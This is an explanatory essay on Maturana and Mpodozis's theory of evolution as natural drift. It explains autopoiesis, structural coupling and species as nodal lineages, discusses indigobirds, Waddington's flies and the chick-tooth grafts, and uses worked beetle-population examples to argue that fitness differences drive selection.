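# Humberto Maturana and Jorge Mpodozis on evolution as natural drift

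## What is natural drift, and where did the idea come from?

Natural drift is an account of how living things diversify. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana (1928–2021) and Jorge Mpodozis set it out most fully in *The origin of species by means of natural drift* (2000). They accept that present-day organisms descend from common ancestors and that some organisms survive and reproduce while others do not, but they deny that this difference in survival, which biologists call natural selection, produces evolution. In their view, a lineage (a line of ancestors and descendants) lasts as long as its members keep reproducing a particular way of living, and ends when no descendant can continue it. They hold that no force drives this process and that it has no goal. They consider the pattern of survival and death that biologists later observe to be a consequence of this history.

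### The account they oppose

In the textbook account, natural selection starts from variation among the individuals of a population. Some of the differences are inherited, and some affect how many surviving offspring an individual leaves. The fitness of a type of organism is its expected reproductive success, usually measured relative to other types. Suppose that half the beetles in a wood are green and half brown, that offspring inherit their parents' colour, and that green beetles leave on average 2 surviving offspring each while brown ones leave 2.2. Brown beetles then have a fitness of 1.1 relative to green. If that ratio holds, they make up 52 percent of the population after one generation and 87 percent after twenty. Natural selection is this change in the make-up of a population due to differences in fitness. With mutation supplying new variants, it is also the usual explanation of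 why organisms seem so well suited to the places where they live. Adaptationism is a stronger position, whose adherents explain the traits of organisms chiefly as good or even optimal solutions produced by selection.

The textbook account also includes chance. If green and brown beetles were equally fit, their numbers would still vary by chance from one generation to the next, and eventually one colour would disappear. Biologists call this genetic drift. In a population of N individuals, each with two copies of every gene, a new mutation that doesn't affect fitness has a 1 in 2N chance of spreading to everyone, or 1 in 2,000 in a population of a thousand. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura argued from 1968 onwards that most evolutionary changes in DNA and proteins had spread this way.

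Natural drift is different from the genetic drift that Kimura studied. Genetic drift is random change in the frequencies of genes, which biologists contrast with change due to selection. Maturana and his co-authors are thinking of a boat adrift. Nobody steers the boat, but its course need not be random, because each movement follows from the shape of its hull and the wind and water it meets. Their use of "drift" covers whole organisms and their lineages, and every evolutionary change, including the changes that other biologists attribute to selection.

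Maturana and Mpodozis attribute four assumptions to modern evolutionary theory: that organisms can be better or worse adapted; that the environment they adapt to is already there; that evolution is mainly genetic change, with changes in bodies and behaviour following; and that change needs an outside force, which the environment supplies as "selective pressure". They also think the theory explains some things badly, including the neutrality of much molecular evolution and the existence of non-adaptive features. This description fits adaptationism better than it fits evolutionary biology as a whole. By 2000, Kimura's neutral mutations had been a standard topic in population genetics for three decades. Two evolutionary biologists, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, had published the best-known attack on adaptationism in 1979, and Maturana and Mpodozis cite it. Their own claim about cause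 and outcome is more distinctive, and they base it on an earlier theory of what a living thing is.

### Autopoiesis and structural coupling

A geranium's cells use light, water and air to build membranes, enzymes and other components, and those components in turn do the building. Maturana and his former student Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "produce". *Biology of Language* (Maturana, 1978) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, where the components keep the same network running and also form the boundary that marks it off as a unit. In a cell, metabolism makes the membrane, and without the membrane the molecules that carry out metabolism would disperse. A loom is not autopoietic, because the cloth it makes does nothing to make or run the loom.

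Maturana and Varela deliberately left reproduction out of this definition. A geranium that never sets seed is as alive as one that does. In her review of the theory, *Autopoiesis and Natural Drift* (2004), the philosopher of biology Etxeberria explains that for Maturana and Varela, living systems must exist before they can reproduce or evolve, so reproduction and evolution cannot be what makes them living. She adds that a definition of life that makes no reference to history or to particular materials gives Maturana and Varela little help in explaining how new levels of organization, such as many-celled bodies, came about. They call the geranium a "second-order" system, composed of autopoietic cells, and leave open whether the whole plant is autopoietic in the way a cell is.

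Over a year a geranium drops leaves, grows others and replaces many of its molecules. Maturana would say that its structure, meaning its actual components and the relations between them, has changed, while its organization, the relations that make it a living plant, has stayed the same. If those relations failed, the geranium would no longer exist. Maturana and Varela illustrate the distinction with a toilet cistern. Its organization consists of the relations between a part that detects the water level and a part that shuts off the inflow. Its structure includes details such as whether the float is plastic or wood.

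When a geranium leans towards a window, light on one side of the stem triggers the bending, but the stem bends because its cells lengthen more on the shaded side. The same sunlight fades curtains and makes the roots of some plants turn away. Maturana generalizes from cases like these to structural determinism, the principle that surroundings trigger a change in a system, but the system's structure at that moment determines what the change will be. Fell and Russell, in *An Introduction to Maturanas Biology*, give the example of the eye, where light only triggers chemical and electrical changes whose character depends on the retina. Drivers rely on the same principle when a car fails to respond to the accelerator and they look for the fault under the bonnet.

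Maturana argues briefly that structural determinism applies to every system. If an outside agent alone could fix a system's response, he says, every system would respond to that agent identically, and no observer could tell one system from another. This counts against the view that the agent alone fixes the response, but not against the view that the agent and the system fix it together. If you turn a potted plant around by a window, its new growth bends the other way, so the direction depends on the window as well as on the stem. Structural determinism does rule out surroundings that instruct an organism, but it does not rule out selection as most biologists understand it. They hold that variants arise without regard to what the organism needs, and that conditions then affect which variants leave descendants.

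After some months on a windowsill, a potted plant has a leaning stem and roots shaped by the pot. The roots have also changed the pot by packing and draining the soil and perhaps cracking the clay. The plant and pot have repeatedly triggered changes in each other while the plant stayed alive, and they now match. Maturana and Varela call this structural coupling and also find it outside biology, for instance in the way cars and cities have changed together. A plant that no longer matches its surroundings at all is dead, so they treat adaptation as a condition of living, not a matter of degree. Maturana and Mpodozis call the whole course of such a life a "structural drift" and hold that it happens without effort, intention or purpose.

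### The drift argument in *The Tree of Knowledge*

Maturana and Varela extended this picture from one life to the history of life in *The Tree of Knowledge* (1984), a book for general readers about the biology of knowing, with a chapter on the natural drift of living beings. Because offspring resemble their parents but also differ from them, they form lineages that can vary. Their surroundings change independently. A lineage lasts as long as some of the variants it produces still match the conditions they meet. Maturana and Varela write that everything is permitted as long as organisms manage to reproduce.

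Maturana and Mpodozis's fossil example is a group of marine animals that they call trilobites, most of whose lineages ended around the close of the Triassic period, some 200 million years ago. The names on their diagram are actually those of ammonoids, shelled relatives of the squid. The date also fits ammonoids, since trilobites had died out about fifty million years earlier. The mistake doesn't affect their reasoning, which would apply to any group. They argue that many different structures were viable at the same time, all equally adapted in their sense of the word, and that changing conditions later ended some lineages but not others.

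The best-known image in the chapter is a hill with a sharp peak. Someone throws drops of water from the top, always in the same direction, and each drop leaves a trace on the ground. Small differences in weight, impulse and wind send the drops around obstacles by different routes, and the traces, laid over each other, form a branching fan of paths that nobody chose. The peak and the direction of the throw stand for a common ancestor, the paths for lineages and the terrain for the surroundings. The continual loss of height stands for the continual conservation of adaptation. A winding route to the valley is no better or worse than a straight one.

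Maturana and Varela picture the history of life as if seen from above, with the earliest living things at the centre. Most lineages alive today, such as bacteria, algae and fungi, have stayed close to the centre, while a few, such as birds and mammals, have moved far from it. Maturana and Varela interpret this distance as change from the earliest forms, not as progress.

The hill analogy makes it easy to believe that variety, and a close fit between path and terrain, can arise without a guide. It cannot settle whether selection is at work, because drops of water do not multiply. In the beetle example, the outcome depended on one colour leaving more offspring than the other, and Maturana and Varela acknowledge that their analogy leaves out the reproductive steps. Water is also a slightly awkward choice for opponents of optimization, since a drop loses potential energy all the way downhill.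 In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright had used much the same landscape to depict selection, with populations climbing towards the peaks.

In this account, randomness comes from the limits of what an observer can know. A physicist who cannot measure every gust and every bit of friction speaks of random fluctuations, while assuming that each drop of water obeys deterministic laws. Maturana and Varela say biologists are in the same position. If the climate cools, one lineage may persist with thicker fur, another with a different metabolic rate, and another by migrating, and each of these changes brings others throughout the body. A biologist can seldom predict which changes will happen, but can identify them afterwards.

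The chapter ends by comparing evolution to a wandering sculptor who picks up a thread, a tin can and a piece of wood, and joins them in whatever way their shapes and his circumstances allow. He has no reason for joining them except that he can. The result is intricate and coherent, but he did not design it in advance. Other biologists could accept most of this. In 1977, François Jacob had compared natural selection to a tinkerer working with odds and ends.

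Maturana and Varela also argue that more efficient animals are not better adapted. Suppose a biologist finds that some aquatic animals use less oxygen than others for what looks like the same effort. Maturana and Varela reply that all the animals are alive, so all have met the requirements for living, and that the ranking reflects the biologist's choice to compare them by oxygen use. They conclude that the fit survive, not the fittest. This is a fair caution against judging nature by an engineer's standards, but an animal that needs less oxygen may live through a night in a stagnant pond that kills its neighbour, whether or not anyone is measuring. Maturana and Varela come close to granting this when they write that lineages with different structures differ in their opportunity to persist as conditions change.

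### From autopoiesis to natural drift

In Edge's *The Emergent Self*, Varela recalls that he and Maturana invented the idea of autopoiesis in 1970. They published it in Chile in 1972 as *De Máquinas y Seres Vivos*. The English text became widely available in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), which also included an earlier essay by Maturana. That same year, Maturana applied the theory to evolutionary questions in a chapter titled "Autopoiesis: Reproduction, Heredity and Evolution". *The Tree of Knowledge* followed in 1984, with an English translation in 1987. Varela added an afterword on the book's reception to the revised edition of 1992.

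Maturana's view of selection changed over time. In 1978 he described it as a process that takes place in evolution as "differential survival or differential reproductive success" and produces the match between organisms and their surroundings. By 1984 he and Varela were warning, in a boxed note headed "Dangerous curve", that the word can lead people to imagine the environment choosing among possible changes, when Darwin had meant it as a metaphor. They kept the word because it was too late to change it, and even described evolution as structural drift under continuous selection. Only in his work with Mpodozis did Maturana treat selection purely as an outcome. He already had the ideas of structural determinism and structural coupling in 1978, so those ideas alone cannot have forced this conclusion. It also requires an argument about what reproduction conserves.

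Mpodozis is a neurobiologist who has studied the visual system of birds, and he worked in the same department as Maturana at the University of Chile. The two published the first version of their essay in 1992, in Spanish, as a special issue from Chile's natural history museum. Its title copies the form of Darwin's, with "natural drift" in place of "natural selection" and a long subtitle about the diversification of lineages. Varela died nine years later, in 2001, so *Humberto Maturana’s view on the theory of evolution* (Podgórski, 2010) is wrong to present Mpodozis as the man who replaced Varela after his death.

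Maturana and Mpodozis rewrote the essay for the English version of 2000 rather than just translating it, and they enlarged it, especially on epigenesis, the step-by-step development in which each stage of an organism makes the next one possible. In a change from the 1984 book, they argue that a lineage conserves the relation between an organism's whole way of living from beginning to death (its ontogenic phenotype) and the part of the surroundings it actually meets (its ontogenic niche). Reproduction has to renew both, so it involves much more than copying genes. They give behaviour the leading role in evolution, which they think biologists have wrongly given to genetics. They also propose an account of what taxonomists recognize when they assign an organism to a species. It is hard to tell how much of this came from Mpodozis, because the essay does not separate his ideas from Maturana's.

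Maturana and Mpodozis's essay is a conceptual argument. They chose not to work through particular cases, and said that illustrating natural drift would need a separate study. Etxeberria describes natural drift as a process with no driving mechanism of its own, in which selection is an effect, whereas Maturana and Mpodozis call natural drift "the mechanism" behind the diversity of life. The disagreement is mostly over the word "mechanism", which Maturana and Mpodozis use for any process that would produce the thing they want to explain if left to run, whether or not the process contains a force.

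In his later writing on evolution with Ximena Dávila, the co-founder of his school Matríztica, Maturana moved towards human culture. In *Reflexiones biológico-filosóficas*, Dávila-Yáñez and Maturana Romesín (2015) treat biological evolution as one theme alongside biological-cultural evolution and the development of Maturana's own biology of knowing. Maturana and Dávila published a long restatement, "Cultural-Biology", with Ramírez Muñoz in 2016. They repeat that an organism reproduces together with its niche, and they attribute the diversification of ways of living to differential survival through the conservation of adaptation, as opposed to "competitive survival of the best". That wording is hard to reconcile with the 2000 essay, which describes differential survival as a result of evolution and not what generates it.

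The rejection of competition had also grown stronger. In *An extract from the second recursive reflection on “the tree of life”*, Maturana and Dávila (2013) write that non-human living beings do not compete at all and only seem to from our cultural viewpoint. This is true of most organisms if competing means wanting to beat a rival. But ecologists use the word for an interaction that needs no motive, and they can test for it. When Joseph Connell removed one barnacle species from patches of Scottish shore around 1960, a second species survived lower on the rocks, where the first had been smothering and undercutting it.

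## How do new species arise by natural drift?

According to Maturana and Mpodozis, an organism's initial structure permits many different lives, and its interactions with its surroundings determine which one it lives. Its offspring continue the lineage by living the same kind of life, which they can do only if they start from a similar structure in similar surroundings. A new lineage begins when some offspring live differently and their own offspring live that way too.

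The essay works through no particular cases, as acknowledged in its foreword, so an example helps. Indigobirds are small African finches that lay their eggs in the nests of other finches, and most species use a single host. The village indigobird uses the red-billed firefinch. A young male learns the songs of the firefinches that raise him and later mixes them into his own singing. A young female learns them too. As an adult, she prefers males that sing them and lays her eggs in firefinch nests.

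### From one life to a lineage

Maturana and Mpodozis use "total genotype" to mean the entire initial structure of an organism. For an indigobird, this is the whole fertilized egg cell, including its membranes, proteins and DNA. The total genotype limits what the egg can become, so an indigobird egg will never produce a firefinch. Within those limits, the bird's body and surroundings shape its life step by step, and the same egg could become a male that sings one host's songs or another's. Maturana and Mpodozis call the range of courses the bird's life could take the epigenetic field. They add that this field exists only for an observer who imagines the alternatives, because the bird lives just one of them.

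Maturana and Mpodozis conclude that genes do not determine any trait. Vargas, Botelho and Mpodozis (2020), in *The evolutionary consequences of epigenesis and neutral change*, support this by pointing out that one genotype can develop into different phenotypes and different genotypes into the same one. The same honeybee larva, for example, can become a queen or a worker depending on what the workers feed it. Few biologists would disagree. When Mpodozis restated the theory in 2022, the philosophers Veit and Browning (2022) replied in *Darwinian and Autopoietic Views of the Organism* that the genetic determinism he attacked looked like a straw man. A geneticist who calls eye colour genetic usually means that differences in genes account for differences in eye colour among people who grew up in ordinary conditions. That claim is compatible with everything Maturana and Mpodozis say about development.

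The ontogenic phenotype, or whole way of living, is roughly what biologists call a life cycle. Many individuals can share it. For village indigobirds, it includes begging from foster parents, learning their songs and laying eggs in a firefinch nest.

Maturana and Mpodozis distinguish between an organism's medium, environment and niche. The medium is everything that an observer takes to contain the organism, including things nobody has noticed. The environment is what the observer sees around it, and the niche is only the part that the organism meets. An ornithologist at a firefinch nest may see dry grass, a thorn bush and a parked car. The nestling's niche includes warmth, food and the sound of its foster parents, but probably not the car. The ornithologist can find out only by watching what makes a difference to the bird. Maturana and Mpodozis compare the niche to the biologist Jakob von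 Uexküll's concept of the Umwelt, the world as an animal perceives and acts on it.

Under this definition, a niche cannot exist before the organism that lives in it, because the organism isn't there yet to meet its surroundings. Firefinches were presumably building nests before any indigobird laid in one, but the nests were not yet part of an indigobird's niche. Maturana and Mpodozis conclude that organisms do not evolve to fit an environment that is already there, but this doesn't follow from the definition alone. Ecologists usually use "empty niche" to mean conditions in which some species could live, and they can describe such conditions in advance, for instance when they predict where an introduced weed will spread. Maturana and Mpodozis also write that the medium itself does not exist beforehand, because it appears only when an observer picks out an organism. That may be true of descriptions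 of the medium, but the nests existed before anyone described them. Elsewhere in the essay, Maturana and Mpodozis treat the medium as changing by its own dynamics, independently of the organisms in it.

Etxeberria explains that Maturana and Varela had already distinguished reproduction from replication, as when a factory turns out cars, and from copying, as when someone works from a model. In reproduction, a thing divides into two things of its own kind, as when someone breaks a bunch of grapes in two. Offspring therefore inherit much more of the parent's material than its genes. In the 2000 essay, Maturana and Mpodozis add that the right surroundings must recur too, and they call the whole process systemic reproduction. For example, a female indigobird lays her egg in a firefinch nest because she was raised in one, so her young will hear the songs she heard. If the firefinches died out,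 this way of living would end even if every indigobird gene were intact.

Now suppose a few females lay in the nests of a different finch species. Their sons will sing the new host's songs, and their daughters will look for males that sing them and for nests of the same host. In work published in 2000, the ornithologist Robert Payne and his colleagues tested this in captivity by having Bengalese finches, which are not a natural host, raise village indigobirds. The males grew up to sing Bengalese finch songs, and the females laid in Bengalese finch nests. A new way of living can apparently start to repeat itself within a generation or two, without any new mutation.

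Maturana and Mpodozis also allow for slower beginnings, in which the way of living changes in each of several generations before one version starts to recur. They call every such origin a jump, large or small depending on how many generations it takes, so their jumps are compatible with a fossil record that looks gradual. A lineage can also begin when different organisms start to live and reproduce together, as fungi and algae do in lichens.

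It is harder to say when a lineage has ended. Indigobirds that switch hosts have given up one way of living, but they still live as indigobirds, as finches and as birds. Maturana and Mpodozis accept this and describe each organism as the carrier of many lineages at once. A human being carries the primate, mammal and vertebrate ways of living as well as the human one. Whether a lineage has continued depends on the level at which someone describes it, and the essay gives no rule for how much change ends one. In his *Author's Response* (2022) to critics of his restatement, Mpodozis conceded that he had not defined his main notions rigorously or explicitly enough.

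### Behaviour leads and genes follow

Genes come into this account after the new way of living has begun. If the indigobirds with the new host persist, their lineage can keep any mutation that still allows this way of living, and it loses those that prevent it along with the birds that carry them. The habit therefore limits which genetic changes can accumulate. Maturana and Mpodozis say that the ontogenic phenotype "pulls along" the total genotype, and they expect genetic changes to make the way of living easier to realize over time. They call all genetic change of this kind "genetic drift", a much wider use of the term than Kimura's.

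Indigobird nestlings may be an example of genetic change following a learned habit. In many species, the markings inside the nestlings' mouths resemble those of the host's own chicks, and foster parents see these markings when they feed the brood. If the resemblance arose after the switch to that host, the habit came first and the genes for mouth markings followed. But limits on change explain only which changes cannot accumulate. We would still need to ask whether selection is needed to explain why the changes that do accumulate should make life easier.

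Maturana and Mpodozis define behaviour as the whole flow of any organism's interactions in its niche, so a root growing towards water is behaving. Their claim that behaviour guides evolution could hardly fail to be true under so wide a definition, since every organism that survives does so by interacting with something. They make a more substantial claim about habits, which they define as ways of living that an organism acquires out of preference. They say that in a large population whose members all interbreed, a habit can guide genetic change only if it also affects who mates with whom. They therefore expect new sexual species to form most easily in small communities with local habits, and they reinterpret Darwin's sexual selection as genetic change guided by mating preferences.

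Maturana and Mpodozis's main example is the origin of birds. They imagine dinosaurs that escaped predators or caught prey by running and jumping, moving their forelimbs to change direction in the air. If each generation grew up to live this way, any heritable change in the limbs, skin or balance compatible with running and jumping could remain. Each change would also limit which changes could come next. Over many generations, the lineage would follow what looks, in hindsight, like a path towards flight, although no animal was aiming to fly. They suggest that whales and other marine mammals may have originated in the same way, from land animals that kept up a habit of feeding while swimming.

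Maturana and Mpodozis present this scenario as a possibility. Fossils support part of it, since birds descend from two-legged running dinosaurs and some related dinosaurs had feathered arms too short for flight. Fossils can't show whether a jumping habit came before the genetic changes in the arm, and some palaeontologists have argued that flight began with gliding from trees. The scenario is also compatible with natural selection. In 1983 Gerald Caple, Russell Balda and William Willis proposed a small running animal that leapt after insects and steadied itself with its forelimbs. They argued that each small gain in lift would have given it better control, and so an advantage.

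Maturana and Mpodozis deny any connection between this account and the theory of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that parents pass on bodily changes acquired through use. A dinosaur that jumped all its life would not have had young with stronger forelimbs, but its young would have started life in a place, and perhaps in a group, where they too took up jumping. Habits don't cause particular mutations, but they affect which mutations a lineage can keep. Maturana and Mpodozis add that a behaviour cannot pass from parent to offspring as a bodily trait might, because it exists only in the interaction between an organism and its surroundings. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin similarly argued in 1896 that learned behaviour could keep animals alive until heritable changes in the same direction appeared.

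Vincenzo Raimondi, who works on the sciences of language, made the argument about behaviour more explicit. His *Autopoiesis and Evolution* (2021) examines what natural drift implies for the role of organisms, and a shorter French version, *Autopoïèse et évolution* (2022), sets three conditions for a new behaviour to found a species. All members of the new lineage must repeat it generation after generation, the lineage must come to depend on it, and it must limit breeding with the original lineage. Raimondi thinks behaviours from early life are good candidates, especially when the young learn them from others. Indigobird song fits this description well.

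Raimondi then describes the new way of living as an "attractor" for later changes in genes, bodies and surroundings. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to approach from many starting points. This is a stronger claim than the one in the original essay, which described limits on change but nothing that draws change toward a particular outcome. Raimondi does not model the attraction. He also writes that the conserved way of living "so to speak" selects among variations, which brings him close to the standard account. He had already applied the idea to humans in *The Role of Languaging in Human Evolution* (2019), with a way of living based on language as the attractor. He places natural drift among "phenotype-first" views of evolution, in which a change in body or behaviour comes first and genetic change stabilizes it later.

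### Species as nodal lineages

Most zoologists learn to define a species as a group of populations whose members can interbreed with each other but not with members of other such groups, a definition that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made standard. Maturana and Mpodozis define a species as a lineage, sexual or asexual, that conserves a way of living together with its niche and that a taxonomist considers "nodal". A nodal lineage occupies a branching point in the history of lineages, so new lineages arising from it will also be species. A lineage that is not nodal is a subspecies.

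Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that live in fresh water and damp moss, show the difference. Zoologists have named more than 400 species of them without ever confirming a male. Since a bdelloid's daughters develop from unfertilized eggs, Mayr's definition would seem to make every individual a species or else none of them, and Mayr accepted that it did not apply to asexual organisms. Yet bdelloids do form distinct kinds. In 2007 Diego Fontaneto and his colleagues compared their DNA and the shapes of their jaws and found separate clusters, much like those of sexual animals. Two closely related species even live on the same water louse, one around its legs and the other on its chest. (Later genetic studies suggest that some bdelloids do occasionally exchange genes, so they may not be a perfectly clean test.)

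Maturana and Mpodozis can account for these rotifers by saying that two ways of living are recurring side by side. They treat Mayr's species as a special case in which the way of living includes sex. But their definition is harder to use, because it explains "species" partly by reference to future species, and nobody can check today which lineages will branch. With Mayr's definition, a zoologist can at least try to find out whether two populations interbreed. Fontaneto's team relied on jaws and DNA, and trying to work out which rotifers were nodal would have helped them little.

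Maturana and Mpodozis have a better argument about classification in general. A lineage that branches off an older one keeps much of the older way of developing, so a cat also develops as a mammal and as a vertebrate. Taxonomists who group animals by features kept in this way will continue to find other features that the animals share. Maturana and Mpodozis use this to explain why experienced taxonomists often formed groups that match evolutionary history without considering evolution. Other biologists give much the same explanation in terms of common descent.

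### Experiments on flies and chicks

Conrad Hal Waddington, a British developmental biologist, ran the best-known experiments on whether genetic change can follow a change in the body. In work published in 1953, he kept fruit fly pupae that were about a day old at 40°C for four hours. Around 40 percent became adults with a break in one of the small cross-veins of the wing, or without the vein. He bred one line only from heated flies with this defect and another only from heated flies without it, repeating the heating and selection in every generation. After a dozen or so generations, more than 90 percent of the heated flies in the first line had the defect, while the proportion in the second had fallen. By the fourteenth generation, a few flies in the first line had the defect without being heated. Waddington bred from these and obtained stocks in which nearly every fly had it at normal temperatures.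 He called the process genetic assimilation.

The heat need not have changed any genes. The geneticist Curt Stern suggested a few years later that the defect appears when a fly's inherited tendency towards it exceeds a threshold, and that heat lowers the threshold. If so, and if the tendency follows a bell curve, then when 40 percent of heated flies exceed the threshold, the average fly is 0.25 standard deviations below it. When 90 percent exceed it, the average is 1.28 above, so breeding has moved the average by 1.53. If only 1 unheated fly in 10,000 would have had the defect at the start, the average was 3.72 standard deviations below the unheated threshold. After the same shift it is 2.19 below, and about 1.4 percent of unheated flies have the defect. Heat made existing variation visible, and Waddington made the defect more common by choosing which flies to breed. Similar selection failed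 when his colleague K. G. Bateman tried it in a highly inbred stock, which had very little genetic variation.

In 1956 Waddington reported a similar result with ether vapour, which makes some fly embryos develop a partly doubled thorax. After about twenty generations of selection, the change appeared without ether. These experiments show that genes that stabilize a bodily change can accumulate after it appears, as natural drift requires. But the selection was artificial. Heated flies in the two lines went through the same conditions, and their genes changed in opposite directions because Waddington bred from different parents. The flies also had no new habit. He came closer to natural conditions in 1959, when he reared larvae on salty food for about twenty generations and let the salt determine which ones survived. Their descendants had somewhat larger anal papillae, which regulate salt,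 even on food with little salt in it.

Maturana and Mpodozis don't discuss Waddington's flies, but they cite an experiment by Edward Kollar and Christopher Fisher (1980) as a good example of a related idea, that old developmental possibilities can remain hidden in a lineage and reappear without any change in its genes. Living birds have no teeth, though their early ancestors did. Kollar and Fisher combined tissue that lines the jaw region of chick embryos with tissue from beneath the developing molars of mouse embryos, and grew the combinations inside the eyes of adult mice whose immune systems could not reject them. This mouse tissue makes dentine, the hard material under the enamel, only when it receives signals from a suitable lining. Ten of 55 combinations produced dentine, and a few developed into tooth-like structures with what appeared to be enamel. Kollar and Fisher inferred that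 chicks still had working genes for enamel that their ancestors had stopped using.

That inference has not held up. In 2008 Jean-Yves Sire and his colleagues searched the chicken genome and found that the genes for the main enamel proteins were missing or broken. Any real enamel in the grafts had probably come from stray mouse cells. In 2014 Robert Meredith and his colleagues compared the genomes of 48 bird species and found shared mutations in genes for enamel and dentine, which suggests that the common ancestor of living birds had lost its mineralized teeth more than 100 million years ago. Chick embryos can still begin to form teeth, though they no longer have the genes to finish them. Matthew Harris and his colleagues reported in 2006 that chick embryos with a particular lethal mutation grow small conical buds like the first teeth of alligators. They also produced similar buds in normal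 embryos by activating a signalling pathway.

The broken enamel genes are better evidence for Maturana and Mpodozis than the grafts were. Once birds lived without teeth, mutations in these genes no longer interfered with their way of living and could accumulate, as Maturana and Mpodozis would expect. Standard evolutionary theory predicts the same decay, because selection no longer removes mutations from a gene that has stopped being useful. Veit and Browning asked for observations that would distinguish the two theories, and suspected there were none.

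## Why do the authors deny that evolution optimizes, and does the argument hold?

Maturana and Mpodozis start from the principle that adaptation is a condition of living, so an organism is either adapted or dead. It follows that no living thing is better adapted than another and that evolution has nothing to improve. They also argue that natural selection cannot cause evolution. Biologists use the term for the difference in survival they find when they compare a population at two moments in its history, and that difference is a result of evolution.

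They apply the first argument even to an animal that looks close to death. In their view, it is adapted as long as it lives, and anyone who calls it poorly adapted is expressing an opinion about how such an animal ought to live. For the same reason, they replace "survival of the fittest", which suggests a ranking with a winner, with "survival of the fit", much as Maturana and Varela did in 1984.

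The conclusion that evolution has nothing to improve doesn't follow. Every beetle is either alive or dead at the end of winter, with no degrees in between, but one type of beetle may survive more often than another. Biologists who call a type better adapted usually mean this kind of difference. Maturana and Mpodozis define "adaptation" so that it doesn't cover such differences, but their definition doesn't make the differences go away.

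### Two viable types

In a variation on the earlier example of green and brown beetles, green ones leave on average 1.00 surviving offspring each, brown ones leave 1.05, and only 1 percent are brown at the start. After t generations the ratio of brown to green is (1/99) × 1.05^t. Brown beetles make up about 57 percent of the population after 100 generations and 99 percent after 200.

Both types are viable throughout. If the wood has unlimited room, the number of green beetles is still 990 after 200 generations, while there are some 173,000 brown ones. If the wood has room for only 1,000 beetles, about six are green after 200 generations, and the expected number of green beetles falls below one after roughly 240. Knowing only that both colours could live in the wood would give no reason to predict either outcome.

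These figures leave out chance. In a wood with room for 1,000 beetles, ten brown ones with a 5 percent advantage would take over only about 63 percent of the time, and would otherwise die out. Maturana and Mpodozis mention Kimura's phrase "survival of the lucky" as partly anticipating their view. But luck alone would give the ten beetles a 1 percent chance of taking over, so most of the 63 percent is due to their advantage.

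Maturana and Mpodozis would reply that it is the observer who makes the comparison. Each beetle lives or dies because of what happens in its own life, and nothing in that life is 5 percent better than anything else. A biologist works out the percentages afterwards. The "statisticalists" in philosophy of biology hold a similar view. Fábregas-Tejeda and Ramsey (2024), in *Driftability and niche construction*, describe a long dispute between these philosophers, who regard fitness and selection as summaries of the many causes acting on individual organisms, and "causalists", who hold that differences in fitness can themselves cause evolutionary change. But statisticalists still use differences in fitness to explain why one type becomes common, and do not conclude that all living types are on a par.

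The reply is right that births and deaths happen to individuals. But in a crowded wood, a leaf eaten by a brown beetle is not available to a green one, so a green beetle's chances depend on how many brown beetles there are and how well they feed. This is true whether or not a biologist observes it. Even in a wood with unlimited room, explaining the 57 percent requires the difference between 1.05 and 1.00, which is not a fact about any single beetle's life.

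### Results, causes and tautologies

Maturana and Mpodozis are right that differential survival cannot cause itself. Their objection would work against someone who explained the spread of brown beetles by saying that brown beetles had spread, but biologists usually cite a cause, such as birds finding brown beetles harder to see. Biologists use "selection" both for the process in which an inherited difference affects survival and for the outcome, much as "erosion" can mean the wearing away of a cliff or the resulting damage. Maturana and Mpodozis use the word only for the outcome.

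An outcome can also cause what happens next. Suppose a million beetles are born each generation, and a mutation useful only to brown beetles arises in one birth in a million. When 1 percent of the beetles are brown, a brown beetle with the mutation appears about once in a hundred generations. If selection raises the brown share to 99 percent, one appears about once a generation. Selection does not produce the mutation, but it makes a brown beetle with the mutation 99 times as likely. Biologists who credit selection with building complicated organs are thinking of long series of such steps.

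"Survival of the fittest" has often been criticized as a tautology, a statement true by definition. If the fittest are whichever organisms survive, the phrase means only that survivors survive. The usual answer is to define fitness by the expected number of offspring instead of the actual number. Fábregas-Tejeda and Ramsey compare this to a die, whose average roll is 3.5 even if it has just landed on 5. On this definition, the fitter type can die out through bad luck, so it is not a tautology to say that fitter types tend to spread.

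"Survival of the fit" has no such defence, because Maturana and Mpodozis define the fit as the organisms that stay alive. They seem untroubled by this, and end their main text by agreeing that evolution is "a tautological phenomenon, as all natural phenomena are". Strictly, only statements can be tautologies, so they may mean that once living things reproduce with variation in changing surroundings, the rest follows without any extra force. But early in the essay they require a scientific explanation to lead to further observations that someone can make, and a tautology leads to none. Their claim that habits can change before genes do is testable, but it doesn't depend on their definition of adaptation.

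### Satisficing in *The Embodied Mind*

Varela had by then published a version of the argument that relies more on evidence, in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), a book about cognitive science written with Thompson and Rosch. They argue that selection discards whatever is incompatible with survival and reproduction and lets anything else stay, so it does not guide organisms towards the best design. They call this satisficing, which means settling on a solution that is good enough without looking for the best one.

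They illustrate it with a man called John who needs a suit. He could have a tailor make one to his exact measurements, or he could choose the best fit from the shops. In real life, he also thinks about his boss, his girlfriend and his money, and he ends up with a suit that meets some loose requirements but isn't the best answer to any of them.

The biological counterpart is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. Such a gene may improve one trait and harm another, so the result is a compromise. Varela and colleagues also cite a family of lungless salamanders whose skeletons have hardly changed in more than fifty million years, although their predators and food have changed and living members differ considerably in their genes. They acknowledge that logic alone, or a few isolated observations, cannot refute adaptationism. Their position is more careful than that of the 2000 essay,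 where much of the argument depends on a definition.

Pleiotropy is good evidence against perfect design, but selection can still favor a gene that has both helpful and harmful effects. A gene that raises the number of offspring by 8 percent through one trait and lowers it by 3 percent through another will spread much like the brown beetles' gene, because the net gain is about 5 percent. If selection removed only unviable organisms, it would leave both green and brown beetles and would not change their proportions.

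The idea still has defenders. Magnon and Corbara (2022), in *When the “satisficing” is the new “fittest”*, apply it to cognition and culture, and describe adaptationism as the view that selection should favour only phenotypes that optimize fitness. This leaves out the most ordinary case, in which brown beetles spread because they do better than green ones, even if a speckled beetle would do better still. In population geneticists' models, selection requires only that one type be fitter than another, and the fitter type may be far from the fittest possible.

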